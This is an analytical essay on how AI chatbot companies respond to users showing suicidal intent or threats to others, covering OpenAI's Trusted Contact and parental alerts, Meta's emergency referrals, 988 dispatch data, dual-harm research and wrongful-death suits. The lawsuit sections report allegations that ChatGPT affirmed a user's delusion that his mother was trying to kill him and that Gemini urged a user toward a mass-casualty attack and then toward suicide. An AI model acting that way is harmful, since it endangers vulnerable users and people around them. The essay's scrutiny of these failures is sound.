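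A user who contacts 988 may not reach a local counsellor. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, explains that 988 generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, but texts and chats by area code or zip code. A student in Boston who texts from a phone with a Texas number may therefore reach a counsellor in Texas who doesn't know Boston's clinics. The government plans to start using location to route texts by April 2027.

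Crisis lines would also need more staff if chatbots became better at persuading people to call. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts over 23 million calls, texts and chats to 988 since July 2022, or roughly 120,000 a week. By the rough estimate given earlier, 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week may be stating suicidal intent. They live all over the world, but demand would rise noticeably if even a few percent of them contacted a crisis line.

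### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. The feature resembles an advance directive, in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them if they become too ill to decide.

The feature works only on personal ChatGPT accounts, not in the shared workspaces that employers and universities use. The user picks one adult in the settings and supplies that person's email address and, preferably, phone number. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If they decline or don't answer, the user has to choose someone else. OpenAI advises users to talk to the person before inviting them, which is sensible but may be hard for someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

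After that, nothing happens until OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation that suggests a serious risk. ChatGPT then warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start that conversation. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user hasn't received this warning, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and no alert will go out.

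The warning is fair to the user, who won't be surprised by a worried phone call. It also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to stop typing. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so after the warning would stop the alert.

A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation and decides whether the risk looks serious. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour but gives no figures for how often it succeeds. Although an hour is quick for a company with more than a billion users, it is too slow to help someone who attempts suicide within minutes of deciding to.

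If the reviewers are concerned, the contact receives a short alert by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. In its sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern. It asks the contact to reach out and adds that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. The alert contains nothing the user wrote.

Leaving out the chat probably makes people more willing to sign up, since a sister or friend won't read what they said about her. But the contact can't tell whether the user has been thinking about death in general or has a plan for tonight, and will have little to tell the dispatcher if they call an ambulance. OpenAI describes no further step if the contact doesn't respond, and warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

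In May OpenAI described the trigger for a Trusted Contact alert as a conversation about self-harm. The help page now mentions only suicide, so the feature may not alert anyone about a user who injures themselves without wanting to die. Trusted Contact doesn't cover threats to others.

### Uptake and effect

OpenAI has not disclosed how many people have named a contact, though company spokesperson Gaby Raila reports "good adoption" in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

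NPR's test suggests that many users have never heard of the feature. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. As of September 2026, the feature didn't work in voice conversations.

Raila told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user writes about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. That is a poor time to start, because the contact still has to see the invitation and accept it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would rather offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. A question during sign-up would do this, much as doctors' offices ask new patients for an emergency contact.

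There is some evidence that people at risk want to choose in advance, while they are thinking clearly, who should be told. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, heard this in focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. However, these people already belonged to peer support groups and knew how much another person could help.

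Someone who has never confided in anyone may be much less willing to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others. That worry also leads some people to confide in AI. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have support, and miss many who talk to ChatGPT because they feel they can't talk to anyone else.

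OpenAI has published no evidence that the alerts prevent suicide attempts. It could start by publishing the number of users with an active contact, the number of alerts and the typical delay. It could also ask contacts a few days later whether they reached the person and whether the alert had been justified. Their answers would show whether the feature works as OpenAI intended, though they wouldn't prove that it saves lives.

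### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI has alerted parents to signs of self-harm since 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. If software detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company expects some false alarms but considers it better to alert a parent than to stay silent (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

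The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, and parents never see the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced similar alerts about eating disorders, in addition to the existing notices about violence.

The rules for adults and teenagers both require someone to agree beforehand. A teenager can decline the link to a parent or end it at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who then gets no more alerts.

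In August 2026 OpenAI started automatically placing users it believes are under 18 in a teen version of ChatGPT. This gives them stricter protections but doesn't link their accounts to a parent's. A 15-year-old whose parents have never heard of account linking will get more careful replies, but nobody at home will get an alert.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system misses a teenager in danger. They point out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. An earlier test gives some reason for concern about speed. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tried ChatGPT's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found that some took effect late, according to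 TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the delays may not have affected suicide alerts.

OpenAI has also said that it might contact the police about a suicidal teenager, which it rules out for adults. In September 2025, the company wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that it "may involve law enforcement" if it can't reach a parent in a rare emergency. Altman was firmer, saying that if OpenAI can't reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, it "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm" (quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*).

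At the end of that month OpenAI was still working out when and how it would do so. More than a year later, its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* advises parents to call emergency services themselves if their child is in immediate danger, and doesn't mention OpenAI making a call. The company may have an unpublished procedure, but parents can't rely on that.

"Can't reach a parent" is also unclear for a teenager with no linked account, since OpenAI may not know who the parents are. If OpenAI treats them as unreachable, the police would mostly visit teenagers whose parents never set up the controls. If it does nothing, it would leave the least supervised teenagers with the least protection.

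Telling a teenager's parents is easier to justify than telling an adult's relatives. Parents are responsible for their children's care, and a 14-year-old has a weaker claim than an adult to decide alone who should know. But some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home. If a girl's father is abusing her, alerting him could put her in more danger. She can refuse to link her account to his, but he may have set it up for her. Reviewers need to be able to withhold the alert and contact a child protection service instead, but OpenAI's public rules don't mention that option.

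### Meta's plan to call emergency services

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts, similar to OpenAI's, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Staff check every conversation that the software flags. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so its threshold seems lower than OpenAI's "acute distress". The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada in July 2026.

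In the same announcement, Meta said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or a teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. At the time, no company in the industry was known to send such cases to the police.

Meta would be extending an existing practice. In 2017 Facebook started using software to find posts that suggested someone might be suicidal, so that staff could review them and contact local responders if necessary. In 2025 Meta made over 19,000 referrals worldwide from Facebook and Instagram, or about 50 a day. Given how many people use the two services, it must be very selective. Meta didn't say in its announcement how many of these people were in real danger, how often responders found them or what happened during the visits. After running the programme for so long, Meta could have answered those questions, and the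 answers would be useful to every chatbot company.

One can reasonably argue that chats differ from posts, because someone who posts about wanting to die has usually told other people, any of whom might call for help, while a chatbot user may have told nobody. This makes the chat more private, but it also means that the company may be the only one able to act. Meta evidently thinks that imminent danger outweighs the privacy of a chat, while OpenAI disagrees.

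Other companies rely on referrals that let the user decide whether to seek help. Anthropic shows the crisis services banner described earlier. Character.AI added a pop-up with a suicide lifeline in 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters.

### When a crisis line sends help without consent

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 crisis centres, which the US government helps to fund. Its counsellors are a useful comparison for OpenAI because they also talk, often by text, to suicidal strangers who expect confidentiality.

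Under the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors ask everyone about suicide and assess the safety of anyone who has had recent suicidal thoughts. If a person is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to involve them in keeping themselves safe and looks for the least invasive step that will work. For example, the person might agree to go to a hospital with a friend.

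Sending emergency services without consent is a "last resort", but the counsellor must do it if an attempt is in progress, or if someone at imminent risk still can't or won't take steps to stay safe. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and review every emergency dispatch afterwards. The centre must also check whether the responders reached the person. OpenAI describes no such check after it alerts a trusted contact.

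Imminent risk can be hard to distinguish from an attempt in progress. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) explains that some people have already taken a step towards suicide but can still stop, and tells counsellors to work on these people's immediate safety before sending anyone to them.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives figures on how often centres send help, using data from two groups of centres from mid-2019 to September 2023. Drapeau works for the organisation that runs 988.

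| | Local centres that reported data | National back-up centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Calls that led to any emergency dispatch | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Calls the centres classed as imminent risk | 66,209 | 37,924 |
| Imminent risk: dispatch with consent | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Imminent risk: dispatch without consent | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| Imminent risk: dispatch, but responders couldn't find the person | 8.4% | 5.4% |

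At the local centres, about one call in 120 led to a dispatch recorded as involuntary. Among callers at imminent risk, it was about one in four. So the widely quoted figure of under 2% is right for callers overall but not very reassuring for someone in acute danger.

Drapeau warns that centres recorded these events differently, and the number of local centres sending data fell from 92 to 20. Dispatch rates also varied widely, from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls in a 2007 sample of four centres. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but whether a call led to a dispatch probably also depended on who answered it.

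The policy exists partly because counsellors used to do too little. In a study from 2003 and 2004, researchers listened to calls from 33 people who were attempting suicide. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor started no rescue. By 2012, after the network had written guidelines, emergency services went to 77% of callers who were attempting suicide at eight centres' lines. Counsellors persuaded 30% of these callers to accept help.

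A chatbot company couldn't directly copy 988's policy of sending help without the person's consent only as a last resort. A 988 counsellor first talks to the person, proposes alternatives and listens to the answers. OpenAI's reviewers only read transcripts, so they would skip these steps if they called the police.

Scale is another difficulty. If OpenAI sent help without consent for 0.8% of the 1.8 million users who may state suicidal intent each week, responders would visit about 15,000 users a week. OpenAI would match Meta's total for 2025 in about nine days. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because people who call a crisis line differ from people who write to a chatbot.

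OpenAI's refusal to involve the police also protects users less than it seems to. ChatGPT refers American users to the 988 crisis line, which sometimes sends emergency responders without the caller's consent. Someone who confides in ChatGPT because they fear such a visit might call 988 without knowing this. If a user asks whether 988 can send the police, ChatGPT should say that it can, but rarely does so without consent.

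### What welfare checks do, and who fears them

A visit by emergency responders can save someone who is unconscious or badly hurt, so the case for sending help is strongest when an attempt is in progress. It is much less clear whether a visit prevents a death when someone has stated an intention but hasn't acted. The studies Drapeau reviews mostly report how often centres sent help and under what conditions. They don't compare the survival of people who received a visit with that of similar people who didn't.

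The evidence of harm is also incomplete, but it comes from both supporters and critics of involuntary help. 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that an unnecessary involuntary intervention can leave someone with lost wages and bills for an ambulance, an emergency room and a hospital stay. For a person who is suicidal partly because of debt, these costs could make the debt worse.

Trans Lifeline, which runs its own hotline for transgender people, goes much further in its report *The Problem With 988* (2024). Drawing on accounts from people who sought help, the report argues that hotlines do harm when they lead to police involvement and psychiatric hospitalization, and that crisis care should depend on consent. In Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, the suicide researcher Emily Krebs welcomes 988's search for alternatives but calls hotlines unsafe "as long as involuntary hospitalization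 is on the table". These critics document real harms to particular people, but their accounts can't show how common such harms are or how many of the people responders visited would otherwise have died.

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that they might have to go to hospital and 23% that they could end up in jail. A far smaller share of calls leads to an involuntary dispatch.

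But the poll measured worry, not what people do in a crisis. Fear of the police may be one reason so few people in crisis use 988, but some have never heard of it or don't want to talk to a stranger. Even so, calls rose by about 87% and texts by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO. Growing publicity probably explains much of this. The figures suggest that a service can keep the power to send help and still attract more people, but they don't show how many stayed away.

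The effect could be larger for a chatbot, because many people turn to ChatGPT knowing it won't intervene if they are in danger, whereas people who call a crisis line expect someone to. If OpenAI started calling the police, those users might hide their plans or switch to software that nobody monitors. Meta could help test this by measuring whether people disclose less to Meta AI after the company starts contacting emergency services.

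### What bereaved families say should have happened

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Maria Raine complained to NBC News that the chatbot knew Adam was planning suicide but "doesn't do anything", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. In their complaint, the Raines asked the court to make OpenAI report suicidal minors to their parents and automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

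OpenAI has since met the first demand for families with linked accounts. Meeting the second could cut a user off from encouragement to get help. The Raines wanted to know what was happening to their son so that they could act, and neither demand was for a police visit.

Other parents have brought similar cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a parent's claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent a suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

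A California court is handling a number of the mental health cases together. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement because the first filings often leave out important circumstances. This is a fair point about what caused each death, but it doesn't address the more general complaint that a user's chats with ChatGPT may reveal a danger the user's family knows nothing about.

The complaint is most serious for an adult who has named no trusted contact. If such a user tells ChatGPT how and when they intend to die, OpenAI's software may recognise the danger, and ChatGPT will give them a phone number. But OpenAI describes no human review for this user, and nobody who could reach them in person will be told. The user may have named nobody because they are isolated or think they are a burden, which are also reasons to worry about them. A system that relies on users to name a contact in advance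 will therefore fail some of the people who need it most.

OpenAI could reply that a visit from armed police wouldn't clearly help. Nobody has shown that welfare checks reduce suicides among people who have only stated an intention, and the visits can be frightening and expensive, and are occasionally violent. The user could have chosen a contact and didn't, and a company should hesitate before overriding that choice. Some people might also stop confiding in ChatGPT.

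This reply is a good argument against sending the police to everyone who states an intention to die, but a poor one for offering only a phone number, because there are several options in between. OpenAI could ask every adult at sign-up whether they want to name a contact. It could also bring a counsellor into the chat, as Canada's Bill C-34 would in effect require. The counsellor could ask the questions that a reviewer can't, and would decide whether to call emergency services only after trying everything else. Providing counsellors would be expensive, and users should know before accepting one that the counsellor may have to send help.

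An attempt in progress needs a separate rule. When someone writes that they have already acted, overreacting to a passing thought is less of a concern, and American and Canadian privacy law has exceptions for such emergencies. ChatGPT should urge the user to call an ambulance and ask whether someone nearby can help. Some users will agree, as nearly a third of the 988 callers in this situation did. If the user can't or won't call, OpenAI should try to send an ambulance, even though the local dispatcher may send police as well. OpenAI would need staff who can respond within minutes, because the one-hour target for Trusted Contact would be too slow.

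## When intent moves between self and others

OpenAI's rules treat a risk of suicide and a threat to others as separate cases, but some people are a danger to both themselves and someone else. Researchers use the term "dual harm" when the same person self-harms and is violent towards others. The two acts can be years apart, or minutes apart when someone kills a relative and then themselves.

### How often the two overlap

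The largest study, *Association Between Deliberate Self-harm and Violent Criminality* (Sahlin et al., 2017), used Swedish national registers to follow about 1.85 million people born between 1982 and 1998. People who had received medical care for self-harm were nearly five times as likely as others to be convicted later of a violent crime. The ratio fell to about 1.8 when the researchers accounted for psychiatric illness and social background, so most of the link seems to come from problems that make both self-harm and violent crime more likely.

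Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues (2019) tested the role of family background in a British cohort of 2,232 twins. Twins who had self-harmed were three times as likely to commit a violent crime as co-twins who had not, according to *The inter-connections between self-harm and aggressive behaviours*. Because the twins grew up in the same home, their parents' income or divorce can't explain the difference, but something only one twin experienced, such as an assault or a drug problem, still could.

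Estimates of how common dual harm is depend on whom researchers ask and what they count. In *Self-, other-, and dual-harm during adolescence*, Steinhoff, Bechtiger and colleagues (2023) asked 1,482 young people about their own behaviour at ages 13, 15 and 17. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Risk of Subsequently Engaging in Self-Harm and Violence* cites a lower figure from a study that counted only violent crime. The other ranges in the table come from *The inter-connections between self-harm and aggressive behaviours*.

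| Group | Share with dual harm |
|---|---|
| People living in the community | Up to 5% |
| Adolescents, by their own account, between 13 and 17 | 7.2% |
| Adolescents, counting only violent crime | 2.9% |
| Prisoners | 11–15% |
| Patients of forensic mental health services | 19–56% |

People who have self-harmed are more likely to have also been aggressive. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* describes a review of 23 studies. In most of them, more than 20% of people who had self-harmed had also been aggressive, and in one the share reached 74%.

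These figures are of little help in understanding a user who writes that they want to die, because the categories they measure are broad. "Aggression" can mean a fight at school. "Violent crime" in the Danish registers behind *Self-harm and violent criminality linked with parental death during childhood* includes threats, robbery and carrying a weapon in public. *Comparison of suicide risk and other outcomes among boys and girls*, which followed 110,072 young psychiatric patients in Stockholm, could not separate suicidal self-harm from other self-harm because clinicians did not record intent in the early years.

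Timing is also a problem, because a chatbot company needs to know about changes within an evening. Several studies in *A systematic review of the co-occurrence of self-harm and aggression* identified dual harm by checking who appeared in both a record of self-harm and a record of violence, so someone who cut themselves at 15 and hit a stranger at 24 would count. *Childhood predictors of self-harm, externalised violence and transitioning to dual harm* (Steeg, Farooq and colleagues, 2023) examined how people move from one to both, but over years of adolescence.

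### The absolute risk, and the history of attackers

Most suicidal people are never violent towards anyone. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group that collects news reports, counts roughly ten murder-suicides a week, or a little over 500 a year. So about one suicide in a hundred follows a killing. If three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years, as Litman estimated, then roughly one high-risk person in 3,000 would kill someone else first. This crude estimate leaves out people who kill and survive, but it is far below the 20% or more in the studies of aggression.

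Suicidal thoughts are common among people who carry out mass attacks. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education reported that 78% of 41 school attackers had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts at some point. Silver and colleagues found the same for 48% of the 63 active shooters they studied.

A suicidal statement on its own is almost no reason to suspect someone of planning an attack. About 30 of the 63 shooters had been suicidal, but tens of millions of Americans seriously considered suicide during the 14 years in which the attacks took place. A threat to attack others, however, is a very good reason to ask about suicide, because there may be an even chance that the person is suicidal. If a protocol includes only one of these checks, it should check users who threaten others for suicide risk. OpenAI's published account of its violence reviews doesn't mention doing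 so.

### Four routes from one to the other

Some people have problems that lead to both self-harm and violence towards others, without either causing the other. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* lists bad childhood experiences, impulsivity and difficulty handling emotions among the shared risk factors. *The inter-connections between self-harm and aggressive behaviours* adds psychotic symptoms and dependence on drugs or alcohol. A drunk and impulsive man may punch a wall, his brother or himself depending on who is in the room, so the target he names to an AI is a poor guide to who will get hurt.

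A suicidal person who blames a former boss or partner may decide to kill others too, and someone who expects to die soon has little reason to fear prison. The patients in the *Ewing* and *Volk* cases both killed themselves after attacking other people.

A person with a delusion may intend harm without being angry. A man who believes that his mother is poisoning him can see an attack on her as self-defence. Someone who believes that death is a passage to a better place may want to die, or to kill others to send them there.

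Finally, some people who intend to kill themselves also intend to kill their family. A severely depressed parent may believe that the children could not cope alone and that killing them would be a kindness. A detector trained on threats and insults could easily miss this, because the parent may write about the children lovingly.

### The Soelberg suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut home they shared, and then killed himself. Their estates sued OpenAI separately that December.

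Both complaints are based on months of conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* that Soelberg's estate alleges the chatbot told him he was not crazy, confirmed that his family was spying on him, and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. His mother's executor, First County Bank, alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking. According to the federal complaint, as reported by The Answer San Diego, he had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. No court has found any of the claims about ChatGPT to be true.

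The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). When OpenAI tried to stop the federal case, Soelberg's estate argued that its suicide claim was distinct (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*).

Judge Seeborg agreed with the estate when he let its case go ahead. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, and it may have known of one risk and not the other. Separating the two risks makes sense in court, where each estate has to prove what caused one death, but it would be a poor way to run a safety team because the same messages are evidence of both.

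A San Francisco court is handling the state case together with others. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) dates the order joining the first twelve cases to February 2026, and Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the bank's suit. Families were still pursuing their claims in the San Francisco court on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

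The allegations in the press reports describe what Soelberg believed, but not him saying that he would hurt his mother or himself. If he never did, a protocol based on stated intent would not have responded to either risk. The warning sign was his frightened belief that a particular person in his house was trying to kill him. A joint protocol would have to treat that belief as a reason to ask about both risks.

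The case also shows a problem with alerting relatives. Under a scheme like Trusted Contact, Soelberg's natural choice would have been his mother, whom he lived with. If she had received an alert about suicide, she would have been asked to check on him without learning that he thought she was an assassin.

### The Gavalas suit against Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026 over its chatbot Gemini (Fortune, 2026). According to the complaint, the danger to others came before the danger to Jonathan himself.

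Gavalas allegedly came to believe that Gemini was a conscious being, that they were in love and that he had to free it from captivity. The complaint, as quoted by the Miami Herald, accuses Gemini of pushing him to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami International Airport, where he was supposed to intercept a truck. Money 105.5's *Lawsuit* quotes the complaint as saying that no attack took place because "no truck appeared."

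AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* gives the alleged dates. The missions ran from 29 September to 1 October, when Gemini began encouraging him to kill himself, with a countdown clock and a promise that his consciousness would survive. He died the next day. If this is accurate, he went from a planned attack to his own death in about three days, less time than Anthropic took to report the threat against its chief executive.

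BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that Google's moderation system had allegedly put 38 "sensitive query" markers, which cover violence, self-harm and unlawful activity, on the man's account since August. The suit claims that no employee ever reviewed the conversations. Google disputes this. If the claim is true, the system already put both kinds of danger under one label, but this achieved nothing because nobody read the marked conversations.

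Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset", so alerting his father might have confirmed the delusion or put the father in danger. By this account, the plans also came from the chatbot. Software that checks only what users write could miss a user who agrees to a mission in a few words, so the software has to check the chatbot's replies too.

### Both signs in the Tumbler Ridge account

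The Tumbler Ridge shooter also killed herself after attacking others. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT recommended professional help to her more than 500 times, but that number can also count against the company. A user who prompts that many recommendations and also describes gun violence is showing signs of danger both to themselves and to others.

OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 500 recommendations to seek professional help followed a suicidal statement, or whether the staff who debated her account in June 2025 knew how many there had been by then. ChatGPT may also recommend professional help for insomnia or an eating disorder. Still, a reviewer assessing the risk of violence should see the number of recommendations. That number alone would not have justified calling the police, but a reviewer who saw it might have asked whether she expected to survive what she was describing.

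Bot Mutiny also reports OpenAI's claim that after the company made ChatGPT's replies safer in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the changes and would use a different AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that the changes worked. It also means that in her last months she probably shared fewer of her thoughts with the one company that had already flagged her.

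### How a divided protocol fails

Separate detectors for self-harm and violence can both miss a case whose combined scores would look serious. Suppose a company shows a crisis banner when a message scores 70 out of 100 for self-harm, and has a person read it when it scores 90 for violence. A message that scores 65 for self-harm and 85 for violence triggers neither response, even though a user who is probably suicidal and probably threatening someone is more worrying than one who scores 72 for self-harm and zero for violence.

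The first label can also affect how later messages are read. An assistant already following its instructions for suicidal users may read an angry message as more distress. The classifier by Areias and colleagues uses earlier messages to interpret each new one, which provides context but could also carry an early mistake forward. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a case from a queue marked "violence" may be slow to notice a farewell that suggests suicide.

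If the system responds to stated intent to harm others by ending the chat or closing the account, a user who is also suicidal loses the crisis line, the encouragement to call someone and, for adults with a trusted contact, the only way the system could alert that person. These users may be in more danger than other suicidal people. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Risk of Subsequently Engaging in Self-Harm and Violence* cites research in which young people who had both self-harmed and been violent towards others were far more likely to die before 35 from external causes, especially accidental poisoning, than those who had done only one.

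Banning a user is sometimes still right. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge kept his account blocked. He lost any comfort he was getting from ChatGPT, but her safety mattered more.

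The worst failure is not disclosing a suicidal user's threat to someone else. OpenAI's promise not to call the police about self-harm presumably doesn't cover threats the user makes against his children, and a reviewer who saw such a threat could apply the rule for violence. But if the user has no trusted contact and the violence detector doesn't flag the threat, there may be no reviewer to see it, and by default OpenAI wouldn't call the police.

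### Five messages under each protocol

Suppose a man whose wife has left him writes five messages to a chatbot over one evening. The divided protocol in the table has two detectors and follows whichever label comes first. Under the joint protocol, the chatbot asks about both harm to himself and harm to others whenever it asks about either, and keeps one case file that staff can read.

| What he writes | Divided protocol | Joint protocol |
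|---|---|---|
| 1. He hasn't slept since she left, and wishes he wouldn't wake up | Self-harm label. The assistant gives a crisis line and replies kindly | The assistant gives a crisis line and asks if he is thinking about hurting himself or anyone else |
| 2. He has thought about killing himself, and only the children stop him | The assistant asks about suicide, urges him to call and keeps talking | The same, and it asks again if anyone else could get hurt. The software opens a case file. Only he is in danger, so the company tells nobody without his consent |
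| 3. She has a new boyfriend and wants to move the children away. She has no idea what she has done to him | No explicit threat, so no violence label. The assistant comforts him about the divorce | The assistant asks both questions again, because he is now angry with a particular person. A reviewer reads the whole file |
| 4. He has the children on Saturday, and none of them will have to go through this divorce | The assistant asks if he plans to kill himself on Saturday. Nobody else reads the message | The assistant asks directly if the children are safe with him. Unless he gives a convincing answer, the reviewer calls the police and mentions both dangers |
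| 5. He feels calm now, and wants help with a letter asking his brother to take the dog | The assistant helps with the letter and repeats the crisis line | The assistant doesn't assume that calm means safe. It asks both questions again, and the reviewer passes the new message on |

Each reply under the divided protocol seems reasonable if the man is a danger only to himself. The protocol fails because it doesn't connect the third and fourth messages with the second. If the violence detector had caught the fourth message, a protocol like the one OpenAI announced in October might have ended the chat before the man could send the fifth.

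Trusted Contact could make things worse. If he had previously named his wife as his contact, then after the second message she might get an alert asking her to reach out to him, and she might decide that seeing the children would cheer him up.

The joint protocol has weaknesses too. The father could answer "no" to every question. His fourth message is also ambiguous. It could mean he has decided to drop a custody fight and take the children to the beach, so the assistant asks him before the reviewer calls anyone. Most separated fathers who write something like the third message are only hurt and angry, so the reviewer will close nearly all of these files without telling anybody.

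### Which rule governs

A joint protocol has to specify in advance what happens when the rules for self-harm and the rules for harm to others conflict. The simplest approach is for the company to decide whom to notify based on the danger to others, while the assistant adapts how it talks to the danger the user is in.

While only the user is in danger, the company follows its self-harm rule and normally respects an adult's refusal to involve anyone. Once the conversation shows a credible danger to another person, the company follows its rule for harm to others when deciding whether to disclose, even if the case began as a suicide case. The man's autonomy gives him some say over who learns that he wants to die, but it doesn't extend to his children's lives. Meanwhile, the assistant should respond much as it would to any suicidal user, giving the crisis line and staying in the conversation,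 and should refuse anything that could help with an attack.

The report to the police should also mention the suicide risk. Officers who expect only a violent man may arrive with guns drawn, and someone who wants to die may provoke them into shooting. If they know about the risk, they can bring a clinician or a negotiator where one is available. The report should include only as much of his history as they need to understand the danger.

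Suicidal intent shouldn't lower the threshold for a referral when there is no other sign of danger. When there is already a target or a grievance, suicidal intent should count for more, because it removes one of the usual reasons for holding back. When the danger to others has passed, the file should stay open until someone has dealt with the suicide risk. A man whose children are safe with their grandmother, and who has just had the police at his door, may be closer to suicide than before.

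Keeping a single case file reduces privacy, because reviewers who look for violence will see statements about suicide, and prosecutors or a divorcing spouse might later try to get the file. A company could limit this by letting a reviewer open the file only when another person appears in the conversation as a possible target, and by deleting it after a fixed period if nothing further happens.

The workload of reviewing these conversations looks manageable. If 1% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users who may state suicidal intent each week also write something that might threaten another person, that would be 18,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, they would take about 80 full-time reviewers.

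Looking for both signs together could also make the flags more accurate. In the earlier invented example, only about one violence flag in a thousand was correct. Suppose half of the 900 users planning violence also state suicidal intent, roughly in line with the history of active shooters. They would be among 1.35 million suicidal users. If a detector with the same error rates checked only that group, it would correctly flag about 446 users and wrongly flag about 1,350, so about one flag in four would be correct.

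That is probably too optimistic. People in despair write angrier things than other users, so the detector would make more mistakes about them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, only about one flag in 31 would be right, which is still far better than one in a thousand. But many attackers may never tell a chatbot that they are suicidal, and the other half of the planners would not be in this group, so the combination is useful for deciding which conversations to read first but can't replace the ordinary search for threats.

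### The objection that this stigmatises suicidal people

Many suicidal people already believe that they harm those around them. If someone writes that they want to die and the assistant asks whether they might hurt anyone else, they may take the question as an accusation and close the app. The question could also spread the false idea that suicidal people are dangerous to others. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* describes how people tend to respond to self-harm with care and to aggression with containment and punishment. If a company starts to see a suicidal user as possibly violent, that user could face containment and punishment instead of receiving care.

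The low absolute risk strengthens this objection. If only about one high-risk person in 3,000 will kill someone, the question about others is irrelevant for nearly everyone. Even if only a small number of people stopped talking because of it, the harm could outweigh the few killings it might prevent. There seems to be little evidence on how many would stop.

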